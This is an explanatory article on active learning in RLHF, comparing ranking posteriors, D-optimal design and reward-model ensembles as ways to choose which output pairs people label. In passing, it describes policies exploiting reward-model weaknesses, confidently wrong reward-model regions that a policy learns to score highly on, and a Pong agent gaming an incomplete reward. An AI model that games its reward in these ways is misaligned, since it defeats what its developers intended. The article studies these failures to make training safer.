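# Where uncertainty estimates should come from when choosing which outputs humans compare

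## How comparisons train a reward model, and what an uncertainty estimate adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result but people can say which of two attempts is better, such as summarising an article or making a simulated robot do a backflip. A model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit RLHF with a central role in InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

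People's time is the main expense in collecting comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons of two summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Many methods therefore use an estimate of the model's uncertainty to try to select only the pairs it would learn from. This is called active learning.

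### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the form of the loop that later work follows. The policy, which is the model or agent that produces the outputs, generates a batch, and a selection step picks pairs from it. Each pair becomes a preference query, a request for a person to say which of the two outputs is better. The answers train a reward model, which gives every output a score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. The adjusted policy generates the next batch.

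In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They took three to five seconds per query and judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model supplied the training signal for the rest. This method is attractive because it saves human labor, but it is risky because the reward model's mistakes also enter the policy's training.

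With language models, the outputs are responses to a prompt. Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

### From answers to scores

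Turning a person's answers into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3.5 gives about 0.97. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore determine scores only relative to one another.

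Training looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Over n comparisons, with y⁺ for the output that the person preferred and y⁻ for the other, the reward model minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

A comparison adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave the winner only 0.1. The label pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave the winner. A confident mistake therefore produces nearly the largest possible correction, but only if someone labels that comparison.

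People misclick and lose attention even when one output is plainly better, but under the formula the chance that a rater picks the lower-scored output shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. They also let raters call a pair equal, and counted that label as half for each clip.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), do not train a separate reward model. DPO fits the policy itself to the comparisons with the same loss, but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the policy's probability of an output divided by the reference policy's probability of the same output. This gives every output an implicit score, so what follows also applies to DPO.

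### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted preference of 0.5 can have two causes. The two outputs may be about equally good, or good in ways that people value differently, so that half of all raters would choose each. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few similar comparisons to predict which output raters would prefer. Uncertainty from noise or real disagreement among people is called aleatoric, and more labels do not remove it. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, so a method that uses labels efficiently should select comparisons where epistemic uncertainty is high.

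Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, and the average unpredictability of a model's current predictions. The last of these is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be a bad estimate when there are few labels. Any aleatoric uncertainty computed from a reward model is therefore the model's estimate of how much people disagree.

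Choosing which pair to ask about takes an acquisition rule as well as an uncertainty estimate. The rule is a formula that scores candidate pairs and picks the one to label. Two papers from 2026 show that opposite rules can use the same estimate. Both cite Muldrew and colleagues (2024), and both measure how strongly the model favours one response over the other. One of the baselines in *CoAct* (2026) sends people the pairs on which that preference is weakest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first narrows down the prompts and then chooses the pairs on which the preference is strongest.

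If choosing pairs by uncertainty brings no gain, the estimate or the selection rule may be at fault. Gleave and Irving add that the candidate pairs may all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than choosing pairs at random.

### Three acquisition rules and three pairs

Suppose five reward models all fit the labels collected so far, and three pairs have no label yet. The table shows each model's probability that a person prefers output A, followed by the quantities that the rules use. Entropy measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is: h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, at even odds.

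| Pair | Five predictions | Average | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 from all five | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 from all five | 0.97 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

The simplest rule picks the pair whose predicted preference is nearest to one half, and it needs only one model. Course slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derive it from Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown parameter. For a comparison with predicted preference p, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.03 at 0.97. But the rule ranks pairs 1 and 2 equally, since the average prediction is 0.5 for both, even though all five models predict an even split on pair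 2 and its label would be nearly random. Gleave and Irving suspect that this limitation is a serious handicap with summaries, where noise varies so much from pair to pair that it can obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

The second rule picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across models. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, though they called it a crude approximation to the value of the information. Here it selects pair 1, which has a variance of 0.128, while the others have zero. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets out how the variance of a yes-or-no answer splits exactly into two parts. The first is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the variance of p between models, which represents epistemic uncertainty. For pair 1 the sum is 0.122 + 0.128 =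 0.25, and for pair 2 it is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The nearest-to-half rule depends on the total, while the variance rule depends only on the second part.

Mutual information, the third rule, makes the same kind of split using entropy. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. On pair 1, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Four of the models have an entropy of 0.325 each and the fifth has 0.693, which averages to 0.399, so the mutual information is 0.294 nats. On pair 2, the two terms are equal, so the mutual information is zero.

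Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at this formula differently, by looking for the question whose answer would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly requires updating the distribution over parameters for every possible answer to every candidate question. They showed that the same quantity equals the difference between two entropies of the answer, which take little computation for a comparison. They called the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It favours pairs for which the average prediction is near even but each plausible model strongly favours one answer. According to the Stanford slides, comparing an output with itself gets the lowest possible score, a sensible property that the nearest-to-half rule lacks.

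Some methods rank pairs by the average entropy alone, which is easily confused with mutual information but is the term that mutual information subtracts. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this measures aleatoric uncertainty and steers people towards the comparisons that are hardest to answer. Ranking the pairs in the table this way would put pair 2 first.

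Variance and mutual information usually rise and fall together, but they weigh disagreement differently. Two models that predict 0.02 and 0.32 have the same variance as two that predict 0.35 and 0.65, but about twice the mutual information (0.093 nats against 0.046), because entropy changes fastest near 0 and 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reports, citing Wimmer and colleagues, that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 score 0.19 nats, less than pair 1, where most of the models fall into two opposed groups. This may matter little for choosing the next label, since Bickford Smith and colleagues find that BALD can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually go away but a better estimate of the information gained from the next observation.

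### The pair that no rule selects

On pair 3, all five models give output A a 0.97 probability of being chosen, so the variance and mutual information are both zero. The nearest-to-half rule ranks the pair last. Now suppose the models are wrong and nine people in ten would choose B.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) accounts for what is missing by measuring how implausible the models' predicted outcomes are under the true probabilities. Averaged over the models, this measure splits into bias, epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the last two are the mutual information and the average entropy from the table. For pair 3 they are 0 and 0.13 nats, while the bias is 2.10. Almost everything wrong with the predictions is therefore bias, the only term that nobody can compute from the models. It depends on what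 people actually prefer, which the query is meant to find out.

A label on pair 3 would probably help a lot. The labeler would choose B nine times in ten, and because the models gave B a probability of only 0.03, that label would push their scores strongly in the right direction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates on reward models, classes such predictions as "confident false", meaning that the range of plausible scores for one output lies wholly above the range for the other but the ranking is wrong.

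A confidently wrong region is a set of outputs that the reward model misjudges while its uncertainty estimate is low. One pair from such a region in a test set lowers accuracy slightly. In the training loop it can do more harm, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, and outputs like A in pair 3 score highly by mistake. The safety question about choosing queries by uncertainty is whether the acquisition rule will also direct human comparisons away from these outputs, leaving the loop with no obvious way to correct itself.

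### Measuring what selection saves

The usual argument for these rules is that they reduce labeling costs. Label efficiency measures this saving as the ratio of the labels that two methods need to reach the same performance. If one method needs 5,000 labels to reach a given level and another needs 10,000, the first has a label efficiency of 2 relative to the second.

How many labels a method saves depends on the method it is compared with. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that its method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what a conventional pipeline achieved with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. The conventional pipeline collected all its comparisons on responses from the initial model and trained the policy only afterwards. The new method updated the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, changed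 the policy's update formula, and chose pairs by the variance rule, so the tenfold figure reflects all of these changes together. The labels all came from a simulated judge, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than from people.

Isolating the effect of choosing pairs requires a baseline with the same loop and the same number of labels, but with pairs picked at random. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version close to this, and it is the relevant baseline for judging how many labels choosing saves.

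Random choice means different things depending on where the candidates come from. In one design, they come from a fixed pool. Gleave and Irving took about 93,000 existing human comparisons of summaries, hid the answers, and let each method reveal 4,096 of them. At every step, the method saw sixteen pairs drawn at random and picked one. In the other design, the current policy writes new candidates. Asghari and colleagues had it write sixteen responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and sent the judge the pair with the highest variance. Oh and colleagues also pair new responses from the current policy, and their random baseline draws uniformly from those pairs.

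A selection rule applied to a fixed pool can choose only from the pairs in it. Gleave and Irving caution that this may understate what active learning can do, since newly written pairs could be more informative. Fresh outputs also change the random baseline. They are on-policy, meaning that the current version of the policy in training produced them, so even a randomly chosen pair concerns something the policy now does. Kaufmann and colleagues note that queries about behaviour the policy will never show are wasted, and random choice among fresh outputs largely avoids that waste. People have already labelled the fixed pools, but fresh outputs have no labels, so experiments with them need a judge for every pair. In most recent work on language models, that judge is another AI model.

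### Where the five models come from

The example took five plausible reward models as given. In practice, researchers have three main sources of uncertainty estimates. A ranking posterior is a probability distribution over the scores of outputs, or over the weights that produce them, given the comparisons so far; the five models would be five draws from it. A reward-model ensemble consists of several reward models, or several scoring heads on one model, and researchers treat the spread of their scores as epistemic uncertainty. Policy disagreement is the extent to which policies that are all plausible given the labels would differ in behaviour, rather than in the scores they imply. Researchers can also use a stand-in computed from one policy, such as the entropy of its responses.

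These sources differ in how many labels, if any, their estimates save compared with choosing queries at random. They also differ in whether their estimates miss pairs like the third one, where every plausible version of the reward model makes the same wrong prediction.

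## The case for statistical ranking posteriors

A ranking posterior starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over scores before anyone has compared any outputs. Each answer then updates it by Bayes' rule. If the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer,

posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × Π σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

with one factor in the product for every comparison so far. The spread of the result follows from two assumptions that anyone can read and dispute: the prior, and the model of how people choose. Supporters of this approach add that updates can be cheap and that, under those assumptions, they can sometimes prove how many labels are enough.

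A posterior over separate scores is simpler, but a posterior over the weights that produce the scores also covers outputs that nobody has compared.

### A posterior over a fixed list of outputs

A normal distribution is a common prior for each score, but multiplying it by logistic functions does not give another normal distribution, so most methods use a normal approximation. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player and updates both after every game. It links skill to the chance of winning through the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic function, but the two are so similar in shape that the choice makes little practical difference.

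Suppose a posterior of this kind describes three responses to one prompt. Response A has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and B has a mean of 0.9 and the same standard deviation. C has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger because C has appeared in almost no comparisons. If the scores are independent, the difference between any two is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. B's score minus C's has a mean of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and a variance of 0.09 + 2.25 = 2.34. Averaging over these distributions, instead of over five models, gives the quantities that the acquisition rules use.

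| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Average predicted preference | Variance of the prediction | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| B and C | 1.4 | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.054 | 0.141 |

The nearest-to-half rule picks A against B, because their average predicted preference is 0.52. Mutual information is nearly seven times higher for B against C, and almost as high for A against C, because a label involving C would change the posterior much more. If a person prefers C to B, the posterior mean for C rises from −0.5 to about 0.7, and if the person prefers B, it falls to about −0.9. A label on A and B moves neither of their means by more than 0.05, whichever response the person prefers.

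Mutual information weights knowledge of every score equally, which may not be what the developer needs. C has only a 16% chance of being better than A, while B has a 41% chance. A developer who only wants to find the best response could reasonably use some labels to compare A and B.

Finding the most informative pair takes more computation as the list grows, since n outputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with an algorithm called ASAP, developed with image and video quality tests in mind. ASAP approximates the posterior by passing messages between scores and comparisons, and evaluates the expected information gain only for selected pairs. It can also choose a batch by finding the set of pairs that links all the outputs with the lowest total inverse information gain, which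 stops the batch from concentrating on a few outputs. In the paper's tests on real and synthetic data, ASAP recovered scores more accurately than existing methods. Earlier algorithms saved computation by updating the posterior only for the pairs they had just selected, whereas ASAP updates it for all pairs, according to *GitRanking* (2022), which used ASAP to rank software topics on GitHub.

### Choosing pairs in Chatbot Arena

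Chatbot Arena is a prominent public use of the same idea, although it relies on confidence intervals rather than a Bayesian posterior. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The items in the ranking are the models themselves, so each item produces many different outputs. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Their sampling rule shows a pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

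P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where v is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of votes it already has. If two pairs have the same v, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400. Because the platform knows the probability with which it showed each pair, it can reweight the votes to undo the effect of uneven sampling. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform also changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models.

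To measure the savings, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the win rates between models to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with their rule and 6,800 with random pairs, a label efficiency of about 1.5. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 and 17,200 votes, a label efficiency of only 1.05. A likely reason for the gap is that a win rate belongs to one pair, while every vote on a model helps estimate its score, so random votes are less wasteful for estimating scores. Because the simulated votes came from the Bradley–Terry model, the simulation could not test what happens when people's choices do not fit that model.

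### From item scores to weights on an embedding

With a posterior over separate scores, the estimate for a newly written response is just the prior. One remedy is a Gaussian process, in which similar outputs have correlated scores. A kernel function k gives the covariance between any two scores, so a comparison involving one output also shifts the estimates for similar outputs. Before any labels arrive, the variance of the difference between the scores of outputs A and B is k(A, A) + k(B, B) − 2k(A, B), which is small when the two outputs are nearly alike. Houlsby and colleagues applied their mutual-information rule to models of this kind.

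Work on language models more often uses a linear head. The model turns a prompt and response into an embedding φ(y), a list of d numbers, and the head scores the response as r(y) = w·φ(y), where w has one weight per number. For responses A and B, let z = φ(A) − φ(B). The predicted probability of preferring A is p = σ(w·z), which is logistic regression on z.

Suppose that each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first response in comparison i, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

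L(w) = −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

Its gradient is Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)zᵢ + w/τ², and training finds the weights ŵ at which this is zero. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ + I/τ².

Each zᵢzᵢᵀ is an outer product, a d × d table of the products of every two entries in zᵢ. Near ŵ, the function is approximately L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). Taking the exponential of its negative gives a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation to the posterior. For any new pair, the score difference has mean ŵ·z and variance

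s² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

A two-feature example shows what this measures. Let τ² = 1, and suppose people have compared 20 pairs of responses that differ only in the first feature, so that z = (1, 0), each with a predicted preference of 0.7. Each label adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the top-left entry of H, which rises to 5.2, while the bottom-right entry stays at 1. A new pair that differs only in the first feature then has a variance of 1/5.2, or 0.19, while a new pair that differs only in the second still has a variance of 1. The posterior generalises to new pairs only along the direction in which the labelled pairs differed.

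Updates take little compute because each new label adds one outer product to H. If the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the earlier labels stay fixed, a standard identity updates H⁻¹ in O(d²) multiplications, without retraining the language model.

### The link to experimental design

Without the prior term, H is the Fisher information matrix of the labelled comparisons. With enough data, its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. Long before language models, statisticians studied how to choose experiments that make this matrix large. D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.

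Adding one pair to the data multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + p(1 − p)s², so the best single pair under D-optimal design is the one with the largest p(1 − p)s². The nearest-to-half rule uses the first part, p(1 − p), and s² is the uncertainty about the score difference. For a normal posterior, entropy falls by half the natural logarithm of that determinant factor. In the example with A, B and C, where each response in effect has a feature of its own, the fall is 0.022 nats for A and B, 0.150 for A and C, and 0.158 for B and C. The order is the same as for mutual information, and the values are close.

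Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue for D-optimal design because it favours pairs whose embeddings differ substantially and whose outcome is still in doubt. An observer learns little about either player from a match between a chess champion and a beginner, and also learns little from comparing two nearly identical responses. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise presents Fisher information as a more principled basis for choosing pairs than the reward model's lack of confidence alone.

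Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The labels came from existing reward models instead of humans. They trained a small neural network on top of the embeddings, and the D-optimal rule used the output of its last hidden layer as φ(y). After each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, they retrained the whole network, so the features changed as labels arrived. They then measured how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

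D-optimal design, with or without a term for the labels already collected, did better than the other rules and varied less between runs. It also beat a batch version of BALD run on a Bayesian neural network. The authors suggest that treating only the last layer as uncertain may make the method more stable. Smaller batches also helped because they kept the estimates of p and s² more up to date. The paper reports learning curves over five runs but doesn't give the number of labels saved.

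### A case where random prompts fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest theoretical argument for a posterior over weights. Its example has N prompts, each with two possible responses, and the first response is always better. The embeddings of the two responses differ by (1, 0) on all but one of the prompts, and by (−½, √3/2) on the remaining one. The true weights point in the direction (½, √3/2), so the first response scores higher by the same amount on every prompt.

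If the number of labels, T, is much smaller than the number of prompts, N, random sampling will probably miss the unusual prompt. When all the answers favour the first response, the best-fitting weights point along (1, 0). These weights favour the wrong response on the unusual prompt and the right one on every other prompt. Das and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98% for 100 labels and 10,000 prompts. Choosing by s² avoids the problem because, after one label on an ordinary prompt, the variance is lower along (1, 0) than in other directions, so the unusual prompt is chosen next.

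How much this matters depends on the measure of success. The proof concerns a policy's performance on its worst prompt, but the random learner's average accuracy is high, since it makes a mistake on only one prompt in 10,000. The worst case is arguably the better measure for safety, because rare failures can do harm.

Active Preference Optimization (APO) picks the prompt and the two responses with the largest s² at every step. If the true reward is linear in the features, the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The bound on this loss grows with the number of features and with the square root of κ, the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) can take. If the most lopsided pair has a preference of 0.97, κ is about 34, and κ rises exponentially with the gap in scores.

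The version of APO in the experiments drops the factors p(1 − p) from H to save computation. As a result, people's answers no longer affect which pairs it selects, so the whole list of queries could in principle be drawn up in advance.

In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. The reward model that APO trained on 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. That implies a label efficiency above 8, on a task where positive sentiment alone decides every label. Policies trained with APO's reward model from 10% of the comparisons beat those trained with the best reward model from randomly chosen comparisons, which used 40%, in 60% of cases.

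The second experiment used Gemma 2B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with a Mistral 7B reward model as the judge. APO again won 60% of comparisons, after 2,000 labels for each method. But Das and colleagues had built the training set to contain many near ties. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the source data, and pairs with a difference above 3 fell from 19% to 12.5%. They say random sampling is more likely to hurt performance in such a setting. The result supports choosing pairs carefully when informative ones are scarce, but it probably overstates the benefit on an ordinary dataset.

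### Whether the width of an interval is the right target

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, accept the linear model but dispute the goal. For predicting which response people prefer, the sign of each score difference is what matters. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 1 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. A rule based on s² picks the first because its interval is wider, although its sign is already clear. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval and picks the pair with the highest result. The first pair gets 1 − 3 = −2 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule picks the second. In the example with A, B and C, intervals of two standard deviations give 0.75 for A and B and 1.66 for B and C, so the rule picks B and C, as mutual information does.

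They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose d pairs share no features, and one has a tiny true score difference ε while the others have a difference of 1. Choosing by width alone spreads labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops choosing the easy pairs once their signs are clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing by width takes 10,000 labels and the greedy rule takes 200.

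One of their tests used the human preference labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They trained a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings, in batches of 50 labels, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice, the nearest-to-half rule, D-optimal design, APO and a fifth baseline. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while the nearest-to-half rule started slowly and almost caught up. This fits the theory, since wide intervals matter most at the start and close comparisons at the end.

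They also used the trained heads to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, the greedy rule did better than every baseline, but some confidence intervals included zero, and its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. Better predictions of people's choices improved the selected responses only modestly.

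Their work also shows that a formal guarantee can require extra labels. Their confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers did not influence which pairs people labelled, and active learning breaks that condition by design. The algorithm with a proven bound therefore repeats every query at the end and fits the final model to the new answers, so it needs roughly twice as many labels as the main phase alone. The greedy rule skips that step, which makes it more practical, but it lacks the same guarantee.

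### Extending the posterior beyond the last layer

A posterior over the weights of a whole neural network is harder to compute, because its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a compromise called PreferenceEKF. The paper's main reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone. PreferenceEKF lets the weights vary only along 200 directions, which are found by training briefly on eight labelled pairs and recording how the weights move. The covariance matrix then has 40,000 entries instead of more than 16 million.

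An extended Kalman filter updates this posterior after each answer. It approximates the logistic function with a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the posterior normal. Each update needs only the latest label, whereas the competing methods refit to all the labels at every step. A full run with active selection took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 for sampling the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The researchers drew 100 reward models from the posterior and chose the pair of outputs with the highest mutual information.

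Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes, with 60 queries per run and simulated labels. Averaged over the course of training, it predicted preferences better than a five-member ensemble and about as well as the much slower Monte Carlo method. However, active query selection improved its summary score by only 0.01 over random selection (p = 0.077), and Zhou and Biyik conclude that the two perform on par. The ensemble gained 0.12 from active selection but still finished 0.05 behind active PreferenceEKF. These differences imply that PreferenceEKF with random queries also beat the ensemble with active ones. In this setting, the posterior was valuable mainly because it learned well from few labels, whether the queries were chosen actively or at random.

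When they switched to labels from crowd workers, no method's active version beat its random version, and none predicted the labels well. They attribute this to differences between the workers, since a normal posterior has a single peak and cannot represent several groups with opposed preferences. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as modern language models.

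Ordinary training corrects confident mistakes most strongly, but PreferenceEKF does not. In its Kalman filter, the update size depends on the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the prediction becomes more certain. Zhou and Biyik note that labels for such predictions lead to small updates or none. They recompute the filter's linear approximation five times for each label, which should soften the effect. Even so, the filter could be slow to correct a confident mistake after a person has pointed it out.

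### What a posterior takes as given

Critics of item-level posteriors can object that after every training update, the policy writes responses that have never been in a comparison, so each one starts again from the prior. Chatbot Arena avoids this because its items are models, and 50 models form only 1,225 pairs. For individual responses, the natural solution is to use a kernel or linear head to generalize from earlier comparisons, but this depends on whether the kernel or the embedding treats the right outputs as similar.

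The main objection to a posterior over weights is that it cannot reveal errors caused by information missing from the embedding. Suppose people dislike invented citations, and the embedding records a response's length and tone but not whether its citations exist. Two responses that differ only in whether their citations exist have the same embedding, so z and s² are both zero. If the response with invented citations is also longer, and many earlier labels favoured longer responses, the head will score it higher, with a narrow interval. No setting of the weights can represent a dislike of invented citations, so uncertainty about the weights will not reveal the mistake.

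Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-trained embedding, but to explain their results they conjecture that the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear in what people value. Retraining the hidden layers after each batch may also improve the features, although the covariance still ignores any uncertainty about those layers. Zhao and Jun keep the embedding frozen on purpose, because changing it would undermine their bounds. PreferenceEKF allows for uncertainty in every layer, but only along its 200 directions. *RewardUQ* tested Bayesian linear heads directly, so the dispute can be judged on experimental evidence.

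Another problem is that the answers enter H only through the fitted probabilities, so labelling more pairs shrinks s² even when the model predicts the answers badly. If the embedding lacks a feature that people care about, their consistent judgements look like random noise, and the posterior narrows around a compromise. A partial remedy, which Chiang and colleagues use for Arena's scores, is the "sandwich" estimate of the covariance. It accounts for how far the actual answers fall from the predictions, and it remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But it measures uncertainty about the best-fitting scores, which can still rank two outputs in the wrong order.

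## The case for reward-model ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without a formula for the posterior. Developers train several reward models on roughly the same comparisons, with chance differences between them, and measure how much their predictions vary. This does not require scores to be linear in an embedding or plausible weights to follow a normal distribution, so it works with any network developers can train. Some of the largest reported label savings on language models also come from ensembles. How well the variation in predictions measures uncertainty depends on why the models differ.

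### The 2017 method and its ablation

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original set. Such a sample misses any given comparison with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and the researchers held out that share of the data to validate each model. The policy trained on the average of the three models' normalised scores. To choose queries, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across the three predictions.

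Three predictions give a poor estimate of a variance. If the members' predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from n of them would be √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance. This error is 100% of the true variance for three members, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. With only three members, many pairs reach the top of the list by luck.

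Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with random choice and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The labels came from each task's true reward instead of from people, with 700 per run on the simulated robots and 5,500 on the Atari games. They report that choosing by variance performed worse than random choice on some tasks. Labelling mistakes cannot explain this, because the labels always matched the true reward.

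Performance suffered more clearly when the researchers collected every query at the start of training, because the reward model then captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The 2017 paper therefore gives better evidence for asking humans about the agent's recent behaviour than for choosing queries on which an ensemble's predictions vary.

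### How to build members that differ

The reward models of 2017 were small enough to train three times. Fine-tuning five full copies of a 9-billion-parameter language model means storing 45 billion weights, so researchers have since looked for ways to make ensemble members differ without storing so many weights.

| Construction | What differs between members | What members share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
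| Separate training runs | Random starting weights in new layers, order of the data | The pretrained model they start from | One full model per member |
| Resampled data | The labels each member learns from | The pool of labels | One training run per member |
| Heads on one frozen model | A small network on top of the embedding | The embedding | Low |
| LoRA adapters | Small matrices added inside the model's layers | The original weights | Low to moderate |
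| Dropout | Which units are off during a pass | All the weights | One model, several passes |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to some of them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. Ensemble members with their own LoRA adapters can process the text differently, whereas separate heads all receive the same embedding. Dropout needs only one trained network. It switches off a random subset of units on each pass, and the spread of scores over repeated passes is used in place of the spread across ensemble members.

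Letting every weight vary does not guarantee that ensemble members will differ in useful ways. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new random final layer and then fine-tuned the whole network, but choosing which outputs to compare by how much the members disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

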